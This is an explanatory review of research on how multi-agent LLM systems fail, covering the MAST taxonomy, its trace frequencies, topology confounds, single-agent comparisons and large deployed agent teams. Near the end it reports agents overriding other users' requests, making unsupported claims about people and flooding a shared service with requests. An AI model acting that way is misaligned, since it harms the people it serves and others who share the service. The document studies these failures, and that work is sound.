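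### Applying the categories elsewhere

Cemri and colleagues tested the finished list on two systems they had not used to build it, OpenManus and Magentic-One, and the annotators reached a kappa of 0.79. The test covered at most six traces, since the paper counts 21 traces labeled by three annotators and 15 of them belong to the earlier rounds. Both new systems were also related to systems used to build the list. Magentic-One grew out of AutoGen, and Sirui Hong, the first author of the MetaGPT paper, also co-authored OpenManus.

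Agreement between annotators shows that the definitions are clear, but not that the list is complete, because two people can agree on all 14 modes and both miss a fault that isn't listed. A better test of completeness is to have people describe failures before they see any list. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports such a test of its own taxonomy, built from 3,211 failed debates between agents. Three annotators described what went wrong in each of 200 debates, and 93.4% of the errors they named fitted one of the taxonomy's detailed labels. But the 200 debates came from the collection used to build the taxonomy, so the result is weak evidence about other systems.

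Researchers who applied MAST to new settings have usually had to change it. Ma and colleagues added two families for their escape-room agents, one for failures of a single agent's ability, such as following a distractor or reasoning badly, and one for errors inherited from an earlier step. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* compares its modes with MAST's one by one. Some occur in both settings, and some become more acute when agents keep their information private. Others change their meaning when agents serve different people, because the same act can be loyal to one person and fail another. The rest have no counterpart in MAST. Conversely, three MAST modes presuppose a shared process, and they make up 20.7% of the October 2025 labels, mostly because they include step repetition.

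*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) goes further and generates a new list of codes for each system. The method produced 13 codes about roles for a multi-agent pipeline working on Frontier-CS tasks. It produced no role codes for a plain solver and verifier working on another set of tasks, because that pair had no differentiated roles to violate. The researchers avoid saying that they "infer" a taxonomy because they think there is no hidden true one to recover. On that view, MAST is a vocabulary that suits systems with named roles and a common log, and developers can adapt it to other systems by removing some entries and adding others.

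### Where MAST's frequencies come from

The table breaks down the traces behind the October shares.

| System | Traces | Share | Tasks | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | 597 | 36.4% | School and competition mathematics, MMLU questions | GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| MetaGPT | 430 | 26.2% | Small programs | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CodeLlama-7B |
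| ChatDev | 330 | 20.1% | Small programs | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, CodeLlama-7B |
| Magentic-One | 195 | 11.9% | General assistant tasks | GPT-4o |
| HyperAgent | 30 | 1.8% | Bugs in real software | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| AppWorld | 30 | 1.8% | Simulated apps | GPT-4o |
| OpenManus | 30 | 1.8% | Small programs | GPT-4o |

The first three systems supply 83% of the traces. All 597 AG2 traces come from a single arrangement, MathChat, in which a student agent works with an assistant that can run Python. Even the 168 runs on MMLU, which is not a mathematics test, use it. The dataset contains almost nothing that resembles an AG2 group chat of five specialists.

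Different copies of the dataset may also contain different mixes of runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 1,242 traces. The 400 missing traces match the number of runs with the two open-weight models, Qwen and CodeLlama, so those runs were probably left out. Omitting them would matter because ChatDev runs with CodeLlama received about eight failure labels each.

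### The same requests in MetaGPT and ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues gave MetaGPT and ChatDev the same 100 programming requests, with GPT-4o as the base model. MetaGPT had 60 to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in verification. Cemri and colleagues suggest that MetaGPT's prescribed procedures keep agents to their instructions, while ChatDev's separate review and testing phases catch more errors at the end.

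They also ran the requests with Qwen and CodeLlama and published a count for each failure mode. The totals by category show how much the comparison depends on the model. Each cell gives MetaGPT's total, then ChatDev's.

| Base model | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 51 / 230 | 32 / 34 | 130 / 29 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 304 / 361 | 139 / 279 | 137 / 161 |

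MetaGPT had 4.5 times as many verification failures as ChatDev with Qwen, but fewer with CodeLlama. So ChatDev's testing phases do not explain the results for all three models, though that explanation sounds reasonable for GPT-4o. Individual failure modes vary even more. With Qwen, the judge model found agents unaware of when to stop in 94 of ChatDev's 100 runs and in 3 of MetaGPT's. With CodeLlama, the numbers were 97 and 76.

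The label for ending prematurely may mean different things in the two libraries. The judge applied it to 47 of MetaGPT's runs with Qwen, although MetaGPT's agents act in a fixed order and none of them can end a run. Presumably, these runs completed the sequence but left the program unfinished. In ChatDev, the same label can mean that an agent closed a discussion too soon, which needs a different fix.

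Failure frequencies also change with the task. In AG2, Cemri and colleagues counted an average of 2.2 failures per trace on school mathematics, 2.7 on MMLU and 3.1 on competition mathematics. In their data, school mathematics had the most failures of inter-agent misalignment, with 1.33 per trace against 1.21 on competition problems and 1.01 on MMLU, although they write that it had far fewer. They also say they used GPT-4o throughout the comparison, but their list of traces pairs MMLU with GPT-4o-mini and has no school mathematics with GPT-4o. If they used those traces, the model changed along with the task.

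### Other systems, other failures

In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) read failed runs from AutoGen-Code, RCLAgent and SWE-Agent and sorted them into seven types. Their percentages are consistent with 29, 19 and 39 failed runs.

| Failure type | AutoGen-Code | RCLAgent | SWE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor division of the task | 34.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Incorrect code | 48.3% | 0% | 46.2% |
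| Ran out of rounds | 17.2% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Missed a critical trace | 0% | 52.6% | 0% |
| Wrong query for metrics | 0% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Editing error | 0% | 0% | 25.6% |
| Looked in the wrong place | 0% | 0% | 28.2% |

Only two types of failure occur in more than one system, and none occurs in all three. But each system ran its own official tasks, and several types, such as querying metrics incorrectly, can arise only in one kind of work. Broader labels would also have produced more overlap, since missing a critical trace and looking in the wrong part of a program are both failures to find the relevant evidence. The table is good evidence that a developer can't use one system's list of likely bugs for another, but weaker evidence that the systems fail for unrelated reasons.

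How much agents communicate also affects their failure profile. In *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), an agent can consult a stronger model while it repairs software or handles tasks from a second benchmark, τ²-bench. The researchers applied MAST to the failed runs and found that ignored input and incorrect verification dominated. In MAST's October labels, ignored input accounts for only 1.9%. The two results are not strictly comparable, because MAST's collection also includes successful runs, but ignored input is probably more common here because the agent receives more advice that it can ignore. The researchers warn that failure profiles should be read together with each system's rules for communication.

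The measured failure rate also depends on the scoring method. In *MASLab*, AgentVerse was scored as solving 79.0% of a set of mathematics problems when a language model extracted and compared the answers, but 25.6% when a fixed rule looked for answers in a set format in the same runs. Human checks agreed with the model-based scoring more than 98% of the time and with the best of the fixed rules 65% of the time.

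A paper may also print frequencies it did not measure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) includes a chart of MAST with rates that it attributes to its own traces. These rates are identical to the October 2025 shares, down to the 11.8% for disobeying the task, so they very probably come from Cemri and colleagues' data.

### Topology or library?

If topology caused particular failures, a developer could predict the weak points of a new system from its graph. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, tested for such a link with 851 traces from the MAST dataset. They sorted the traces into "layered" systems, in which work passes from one stage to the next, "centralized" ones with a hub, and shared message pools. Their chi-squared test compares the number of labels in each combination of topology and failure mode with the number expected if the two were unrelated:

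```
χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

degrees of freedom = (topologies − 1) × (failure modes − 1)

four topologies:    3 × 13 = 39
three topologies:   2 × 13 = 26
```

The test statistic was 409.9, with a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰. The paper describes a table with four topologies and 39 degrees of freedom, but the 851 traces include no decentralized system, so the table has three topologies and 26 degrees of freedom. This error is in the description, not the calculation, because a statistic of 409.9 gives the published p-value with 26 degrees of freedom and about 2 × 10⁻⁶³ with 39. However, the p-value is too small because the test assumes that all entries are independent, and a trace with five failure labels enters the table five times.

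The association is still real, but it doesn't establish that topology is the cause. All 256 layered traces come from ChatDev, all 165 centralized ones from Magentic-One and all 430 with a shared pool from MetaGPT. The libraries also differ in their role prompts, message formats and stopping rules, and Magentic-One was run on different tasks. Any of these differences could have produced the same χ².

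Liu and colleagues also describe a typical failure for each topology. Layered systems lose information between stages, and agents that read from a shared pool reinterpret what earlier agents meant. The published counts for Qwen and CodeLlama do not fit these descriptions well. The judge marked information as withheld or ignored 2 times in ChatDev and 12 times in MetaGPT with Qwen, and 44 and 40 times with CodeLlama. The three modes they assign to shared pools were more common in ChatDev with both models. Their 851 traces also include runs with GPT-4o and Claude, where the pattern may be clearer. However, their descriptions don't always match MAST's definitions. For example, they use mode 2.1 for role violations, but in MAST it means that a conversation restarts without reason.

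### One program with four topologies

Liu and colleagues built a control set of 408 traces to separate the effects of topology from those of the library. They used LangGraph, a library in which developers define a team as a graph. One program ran all four topologies, with 102 traces each. The agents' names, the log format and the stored data stayed the same, and only the connections between agents and the pattern of repetition changed. The runs used eight base models.

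This design suits the question, but the runs were divided almost equally among seven kinds of planted fault and a normal condition, so only about 51 were free of planted faults, or about 13 per topology. In the other runs, the experimenters chose what went wrong. The set is therefore little evidence of which failures a topology produces by itself. The paper reports no test of association for it and notes only that the patterns were qualitatively consistent.

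The control set does show, more narrowly, that a program can often work out a topology from a log without recognising the library. Liu and colleagues' method, which uses a language model, named the right topology for 76.5% of the control traces, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. It had reached 93.8% on the MAST traces, so familiar signs of each library may have made that task easier.

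### What a classifier learns about a library

A second test in the same paper comes closer to what a developer with a new system needs. Liu and colleagues trained two classifiers to predict MAST labels and then applied them to a library left out of the training. They scored the predictions with Macro-F1, which combines precision (how many of the labels given are correct) with recall (how many of the correct labels the classifier found):

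```
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
Macro-F1  = average of the F1 scores for the 14 failure modes
```

Because every mode counts equally, a classifier can't get a high score by recognising only the common ones.

| Classifier | Familiar libraries | Library left out | Score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees using 17 features of the trace | 0.490 | 0.226 | 46% |
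| Neural network reading a numerical summary of the text | 0.296 | 0.127 | 43% |

The decision trees' features included simple ones such as the trace's length and number of lines. On libraries in their training data, the trees beat GPT-5.4, which read the traces and scored 0.372. They had evidently learned which labels usually go with which library. On a new library, they mostly predicted the two failure modes that were most common in the others.

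The paper reports that its own method retains 82% of its score on an unfamiliar library, but this figure measures something different. The method gives a judge model the topology, a description of the topology's typical failures and a table of how often each failure mode occurs in it. According to the chart's caption, the table came from the full collection, including the supposedly unfamiliar library. Elsewhere the paper describes the source as a separate sample of 400 traces from an earlier release. Neither account indicates that the researchers left out the library under test, and they exclude the method from their strict comparison.

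The frequency table may also explain much of the method's success. The extra information raised a small GPT model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 on the MAST traces, where the topology identifies the library. It raised the same model's score only from 0.304 to 0.321 on 961 traces with planted faults from other systems. GPT-5.4's score rose by 0.027 on the MAST traces and 0.036 on the others, so its small gain did carry over.

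### Changing one thing at a time

*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) separated connections from roles in a different way. The researchers studied methods that learn a team's design from examples, using GPT-oss-20B as the base model. One method, AgentDropout, starts with every agent connected to every other and removes connections that seem useless. The researchers replaced either the connections or the role prompts with ones learned for other kinds of task.

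Using connections from a team designed for another task changed accuracy by between −5.4 and +2.8 points across six sets of tasks. Using role prompts from such a team lowered accuracy by between 8.6 and 18.6 points. In this system at least, the agents' instructions affected accuracy more than who passed messages to whom. In one extreme case, a team designed for true-or-false questions scored 0.6% on legal questions, while a team designed for legal questions scored 63.5%. The first team's last agent answered "True" to one multiple-choice question.

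So and colleagues also had GPT-oss-120B apply MAST to 100 logs, and 59.1% of the errors concerned roles or the flow of information. Some of these teams gave the right answer even though their cooperation had broken down. For instance, a "validator" ignored what it had received and solved the problem again. Counting failed tasks would miss these breakdowns, and a stronger base model could make them more common because each agent could more often solve the whole task alone.

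Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, who work for the company Devnull, kept even more fixed. They compared five conversation patterns using Claude Opus 4.6 and the same tools, prompt template and limit on each reply. They controlled these strictly because a team often receives more information than the system it is compared with. If one design makes more searches or passes on longer transcripts, nobody can tell whether its coordination or its information made the difference.

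The agents estimated probabilities for 100 questions from a prediction market without searching the web. The researchers predicted in advance how each pattern would affect two aspects of the forecasts: whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, and how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. Three of the five predictions were correct. Five patterns give ten pairs to compare, so the significance threshold for each pair was 0.005 instead of 0.05, and no pair met it. The study shows that a clean comparison is feasible, but 100 questions were too few to detect differences as small as the ones that occurred. Researchers also can't tell from forecast scores which failures took place in the conversations.

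### Failures that persisted across debate designs

The study of 3,211 failed debates has the most extensive matched comparisons, which isolate a design choice by comparing debates on the same questions that differ only in that choice. The researchers ran 7,300 debates among agents with open-weight models, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-OSS-120B. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers after reading one another's, usually for up to five rounds. GPT-5.4-nano did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed well with the human consensus labels (an F1 score of 0.84 on the detailed labels).

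| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Access to retrieved evidence | Failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions |
| Seven agents instead of three | No significant change in failures; fewer reasoning errors, more suppressed minority answers |
| A supervisor | Less switching back and forth between answers; no significant change in failures |
| Explicit roles | No detectable effect |

The rates of two failures did not change significantly with team size, roles, hierarchy or the choice of model. In premature consensus, agents agree before they have checked the evidence, and in persistent wrong framing, they keep misreading the question after someone has corrected them. These stable rates are some of the best evidence that a failure can come from how agents interact rather than from one implementation. But the researchers corrected for 252 tests, so they could easily have missed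 modest effects, and they compared only two models, Qwen-14B and a GPT model, on one set of questions.

Other errors depended heavily on the task. Calculation errors occurred in 25.9% of failed debates about financial reports and 2.7% of other failed debates. Missed edge cases occurred in 27.9% of failures on one set of programming problems and 3.0% of other failures.

The researchers also labelled 500 successful debates and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successes and failures. Persistent wrong framing occurred in 8% of successes and 60% of failures, and premature consensus in 20% of successes and 71% of failures. The researchers conclude that failing to recover from mistakes, more than making them, separates failures from successes. Part of this follows from the definitions, since a group that misreads the question to the end will rarely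 answer it correctly. The labelling also differed, since the model that labelled the failures was told they were failures, while the one that labelled the successes was not told the outcome.

The researchers explicitly exclude agents that develop software together or work through shared files, so a finding about debates applies more readily to an AutoGen group chat that discusses a question than to ChatDev or MetaGPT.

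### Do better models remove the failures?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that many failures will persist with better base models, but they can't test this with their data. About 56% of their traces used GPT-4 family models, and the newest model in the collection is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

Some failures, such as AgentVerse's formatting errors in *MASLab*, become less common with a better model. On one set of general questions, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen-2.5 did far worse with AgentVerse than with other methods. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions did not, because they could follow the required format. Counting failures only with the small models would have made AgentVerse's design look much worse than it does with a larger one.

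More recent models have fewer failure modes per run. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* applies MAST to 310 traces of agents that investigated simulated IT incidents. Runs with Gemini-3-Flash averaged 2.6 failure modes, and runs with GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Cemri, Pan and Stoica describe how a small mismatch between reasoning and action in the GPT-OSS-120B runs set off a series of further failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* used the same two models and Kimi-K2, and found that step repetition was the most common failure mode with all three, as in the original dataset. But its frequency differed greatly between models, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini-3-Flash.

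Which failures go with an unsuccessful run is less stable. Cemri and colleagues class incorrect verification as a non-fatal failure because it was frequent in successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT too. In ChatDev, it occurred in 20% of successes and 25% of failures. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, the same mode separated the two groups better than any other:

| Base model | Incorrect verification in successful runs | In failed runs |
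|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 14% | 66% |
| Kimi-K2 | 43% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50% | 94% |

The disagreement may be partly due to the small size of the earlier sample, as the percentages for ChatDev and MetaGPT are consistent with just 30 runs each. Cemri and colleagues describe not knowing when to stop as a nearly certain sign of failure, but it occurred in only about two failed runs of each system. The tasks also differ. A program may still work after a ChatDev reviewer checks it badly, but an agent that wrongly confirms the cause of an IT incident has failed at the task itself.

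Better models have therefore reduced some failures without ending them. This doesn't show whether the remaining failures come from how the team is organised, as Cemri and colleagues believe. The best way to find out is to give the same work to one agent.

### One agent in place of a team

In one situation, a single agent must fail exactly as often as a team. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) considers a team whose agents all have the same base model and settings. A single model replaces the team by adopting each role prompt in turn. Let b be the base model's distribution over possible next messages:

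```
team:          next message drawn from b( · | speaker's role prompt, visible history )
single model:  next message drawn from b( · | adopted role prompt,   same history )
```

The team and the single conversation give each possible first message the same probability. The same then holds for the second step, and so on to the end of the run, so every failure is equally likely in both. The single conversation usually takes less computation, since the model can reuse its processing of the shared history.

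This applies quite directly to an AutoGen group chat in which all agents use the same base model and receive every message. An "inter-agent" failure there comes from the model, the role prompts or the speaking order, and having separate agents does not contribute to it. ChatDev is different because its tester lacks information from earlier phases that a single model would have if it kept the whole conversation.

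Experiments with ordinary single agents support the same conclusion. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team, using the same amount of reasoning text for each. The questions required combining several facts, and the models came from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The single agent matched or outperformed the teams, except when the researchers made it hard enough for the agent to use its context. Teams may therefore help when one agent can't handle all the material at once, which rarely happens with small programs or school mathematics.

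*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) made a similar comparison on 729 office tasks, including 330 in ServiceNow, a system for managing company services, and 192 in GitLab, a platform for software projects. A planner and an executor shared the work in one condition, and one agent did everything in the other. Both conditions used the same model and tools.

| Base model | Success, one agent | Success, two agents | Cost per task, one agent | Cost per task, two agents |
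|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.7% | 74.8% | $0.56 | $0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 78.8% | $1.22 | $1.41 |

With the second agent, Opus completed about one more task out of 729. On the GitLab tasks, the second agent raised Sonnet's success rate by 4.3 points but lowered Opus's by 4.1, so even the direction of the effect differed between models. Opus failed about a fifth of the tasks with or without the second agent. This supports the prediction that better models would still fail, but coordination between agents can't explain the failures of an agent working alone.

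*MASLab* compared AutoGen with a single call to the same model on ten sets of tasks. AutoGen averaged 53.8% with Llama-3.3-70B, against 58.9% for the single call, and 57.6% with Qwen-2.5-72B, against 62.1%. Most of the difference came from the two programming tests. On HumanEval, AutoGen with Llama solved 51.2% of the problems and the single call solved 85.4%. Without the programming tests, the gap is 1 to 1.5 points with either model. These averages therefore don't show that AutoGen does worse than a single call in general, just as MAST's shares don't describe AG2 as a whole.

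These comparisons count successes without labeling what went wrong, and Cemri and colleagues' labeled dataset has no single-agent runs. Applying MAST to one agent and to ChatDev on the same 100 requests, with the same current model, would show which of the 14 failure modes appear only with a team and which also occur with a single agent.

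## Whether the failures appear in deployed agent teams

Agents in the four libraries mostly work one at a time, usually on a small program or a question with a known answer. In the teams that AI companies described in 2026, a lead agent divides a large job among workers that run at the same time and share files, databases and tools instead of a chat. A run can last hours or days. These teams can still lose track of their work, as the older ones did, but they can also fail in ways that are possible only when agents work in parallel or serve different people.

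### One lead and 999 helpers

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that the AI company Anthropic set to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The agents had to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. They received 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route to a proof and 47 smaller results that an earlier team had already proved.

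Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access, where it could run commands and edit files. It worked in its own branch, a separate copy of the project, and then asked to merge its work into the main version, where a program graded it. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The developers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. They imposed no other structure. The team had hardly any conversation pattern in the libraries' sense, since no rule fixed who acted next and agents looked up what others had done.

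The design responds to two earlier failures. In the first attempts at a proof, agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. This resembles the failure MAST calls loss of conversation history, except that this project was too large for any single history to hold. The developers solved the problem by moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, had built. According to DAPLab (2026), Prove2Me keeps all statements in one tree and tracks which depend on which. Agents could look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. Each statement also had its own file, so agents seldom needed to edit the same file.

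The other failure came from limited computing resources, not from what the agents wrote. When about 100 of them shared one machine, more than half of the runs ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the developers had to stop or restart them. Separate virtual machines fixed this but left the agents without a common workspace, so the 1,000-agent team had a database. The software also sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to keep going. Such reminders could help prevent the premature endings that MAST records.

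### What the successes establish

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, produced by the earlier team, which used Prove2Me. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days and, Anthropic reported, proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The company's technical report describes agents that wrote statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

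The team of 1,000 then reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third of the output and a seventh of the length. It had a newer model and the 47 results from the first proof, so the improvement can't be credited to the larger team alone.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000. Google (2026) reports that its agent teams solved seven open problems in mathematics and computer science and built a working simulator of a processor.

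These results rule out any general claim that several agents add little. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, review 27 papers and conclude that the cost of coordination frequently erases the benefits of collaboration. But only two of the 27 are mainly about coordination between agents, and the review covers older systems for the most part. The comparisons in the previous section, in which one agent did about as well as a team, used much shorter tasks. Some also gave both sides the same amount of text, which leaves out the clearest advantage of a team, its speed. The earlier team produced about 6 billion tokens, the words and word fragments in which models write. Suppose a single agent could write 100 tokens a second without a break:

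```
6,000,000,000 tokens / 100 tokens per second = 60,000,000 seconds ≈ 694 days
```

A finished proof does not show whether one agent could have produced it in those two years. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a more direct comparison, in which agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, 45 agents that shared a forum found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents that worked independently found 21 using 6.5 million. A separate agent decided which of the team's findings were new and valid. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories where the independent agents had to look, and within those directories the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from its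 freedom to choose where to search.

Proofs and compilers are also unusually favourable tasks. In ChatDev, a reviewer can approve a wrong function and the error carries into the next phase. Lean rejects an invalid step however many agents approve it, so a mistake partway through the project wastes effort but can't make the final theorem false. Reid and colleagues similarly point out that in software in general, programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, unlike in law or long-term planning.

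The results were much worse without such a check. Anthropic also asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game playable in a web browser, but no program could test whether the game was fun. After 12 hours, the games did not run at human speed and their interfaces were incomprehensible.

### What developers report on GitHub

Companies choose which projects to write about, so their accounts are likely to favour successes. Complaints from developers help offset this bias. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) collects 1,196 separate failures from 467 GitHub discussions and proposed code changes, and another 397 from research papers. One software engineer labelled them with help from a language model. A second person independently labelled 150 of the GitHub failures, and agreement on the type of failure had a kappa of 0.65.

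They compared their taxonomy's 65 types with MAST's 14 modes. Every MAST mode matched at least one of their types, but 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. MAST mainly lacked types for failures of tools and interfaces to outside services, runtime failures, and failures in the external environment. The two most common types on GitHub were an outside service or tool not working (26.3%) and an agent misusing a tool (14.9%).

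Li and colleagues also inspected 50 GitHub failures one by one and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 according to the mapping. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures (kappa of about 0.32). Both indicate that MAST leaves out most of what developers report, but they often disagree about which failures it leaves out.

MAST was not meant to cover all of this material, since the GitHub collection includes agents that work alone. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. Their figures don't measure how often failures occur in use. A developer is more likely to report a crashed service than a reviewer agent that quietly approved bad work, and the GitHub searches ended between May and August 2025, before the large teams described above. The research papers, which have different biases, produced a similar gap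 of 67%.

Distinguishing agent failures from external ones matters for repairs. A tool call may fail because the agent supplied a wrong value or because the service was down, and the two can look alike in a trace. A better base model would not help when the service is down. In a small sample of failures with visible fixes, developers repaired all ten external failures outside the agent and four of the seven agent failures in the agent itself.

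Failures of this kind also occur in the traces that researchers use to assign blame. Wang and colleagues searched the Who&When logs for crashes and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs ended after the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent and the surrounding software issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of these runs, the human annotators blamed an agent other than the lead. That agent may well have made a mistake too, but repairing only that agent would leave the fault in the software.

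### Two agents and one file

Agents that work in parallel can destroy each other's work without any mistake in their reasoning. Suppose that agents A and B both improve a shared file of requirements for a Tic-Tac-Toe game:

| Step | Action | File afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads the file | "Players take turns." |
| 2 | B reads the file | "Players take turns." |
| 3 | A saves a new version | "Players take turns. Reject illegal moves." |
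| 4 | B saves a new version | "Players take turns. Show the score." |

B started from the old text, so saving its version deletes the rule about illegal moves. Programmers call this a lost update. Each agent did its job properly, and someone who read only one agent's log would find nothing wrong. If B had read the file after step 3, it could have kept both additions.

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines a broader problem called stale generation, which includes this case. An agent reads a value, another agent changes it, and the first agent then acts on the old one:

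```
B reads item c  <  A changes item c  <  B saves its result
```

B's result does not have to go into the same file. In Khan's example, an agent that books flights reads that a trip starts on 14 June. While it writes the booking request, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent, and the first agent books the old date. Databases have long had the same problem, but a language model may take seconds or minutes to answer, which leaves much more time for something to change. Khan defines three other problems: a tool disappears before an agent can use it as planned, an agent keeps relying on a result that another has withdrawn, and actions take effect in the wrong order.

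Khan's detector found stale generation in none of 600 MAST traces. This is little evidence about parallel teams, because in most of the systems that produced the traces, one agent finishes its turn before the next begins. The upper bound of about 0.5% that zero cases in 600 would normally imply therefore can't be assumed to hold for parallel teams. Khan suggests that such failures are missing from existing taxonomies because agents rarely compete for shared data in current benchmarks.

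Turn-taking does not entirely prevent stale generation, because an agent may read in one turn and save in a later one. Khan set up three tasks in AutoGen with GPT-4o and ran each 100 times. When an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either changed it, stale generation occurred in every run. It occurred in 35 runs when three agents handled a support ticket, and in one run when a planner finished before an executor started. Khan designed these tasks to produce high and low rates, so the figures don't indicate how common the problem is in ordinary use.

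Khan also found related problems in existing software. In deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, Khan reproduced a lost update described in an open bug report. In LangGraph, the component that runs tools could apply their effects out of the intended order. Not every such anomaly does harm. Khan found that up-to-date information would have changed an agent's decision anywhere from never to always, depending on the agent's role.

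One remedy is to lock an item while an agent works on it. In the AutoGen tests, locks removed stale generation completely, but they raised the cost of the ticket task by about 62% with GPT-4o and 124% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The alternative is to check, just before an agent saves its result, whether anything it read has changed, and to make it start again if so. This was usually much cheaper, though it missed 3% of the ticket runs because the version Khan tested did not check agents that only read. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, the extra cost rose in line with the share of results that had to be discarded:

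```
extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × share discarded

share discarded = 10%:   0.1% + 10.8% = about 11% more tokens
```

Anthropic's team of 1,000 agents had some protection against lost updates. The shared database processed each change as a unit, and separate branches stopped agents from saving over one another's files. But an agent that read a note in the database, thought for a minute and wrote back a new version could still erase a change another agent had made in the meantime, unless the database checked for such conflicts.

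### Abandoned work and identical choices

With branches, work that would have been lost silently shows up as a conflict that someone has to resolve. In the fantasy-game experiment, agents shared their code through pull requests, which are proposals to merge a branch into the main version. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 pull requests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Claude Opus 4.6, but merged few of them. The pull requests often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

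Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, merged most of their proposals, but they avoided conflict mainly by rarely editing one another's files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared code and merged it. Judged by merged proposals alone, three of the five models would have appeared to coordinate well. Anthropic also varied the prompts, telling some teams which roles to fill and giving others a chief executive, but this made little difference.

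Parallel agents with the same base model can also make the same choice at the same moment. When 30 agents started work together in an early version of the game experiment, 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests. In one run, it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A large team whose agents all react alike can bring down a service that everyone needs, which is a wider failure than a bug missed by a programmer and a reviewer with the same blind spot.

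### Agents that serve different people

In the systems discussed so far, one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations run agents in a shared environment with agreed rules, and from open environments, where agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority.

In practice, the three arrangements differ in who can act when something goes wrong. A company can change or stop any agent in its own team. In a federated system, it controls only its own agents, and the parties' different incentives cause new failures. In an open environment, remedies depend largely on public infrastructure and collective action. The experiments in the four libraries belong to the first arrangement, since one researcher wrote all the prompts, and some of their remedies would not work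 in the others. For example, the "doctor" agent that repaired corrupted role prompts in AutoGen would need access to other companies' prompts in a federated system.

Some products already bring different people's agents together. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) mention a DoorDash tool that lets several people's agents fill one food order, and Slack channels where a whole team works with agents. To study such situations, they built four simulated settings in which users shared something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group meal, and tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

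Depending on the model and the setting, the agents stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people. A designated leader and clear priorities helped agents that shared a budget. For group orders, blocking agents from ordering until they had read their messages helped. Paliskara and colleagues found that this block fixed more failed orders than rerunning them without it. Comparing the block with reruns is a fairer test than comparing results before and after adding it, because failed AG2 runs often succeeded on a second try.

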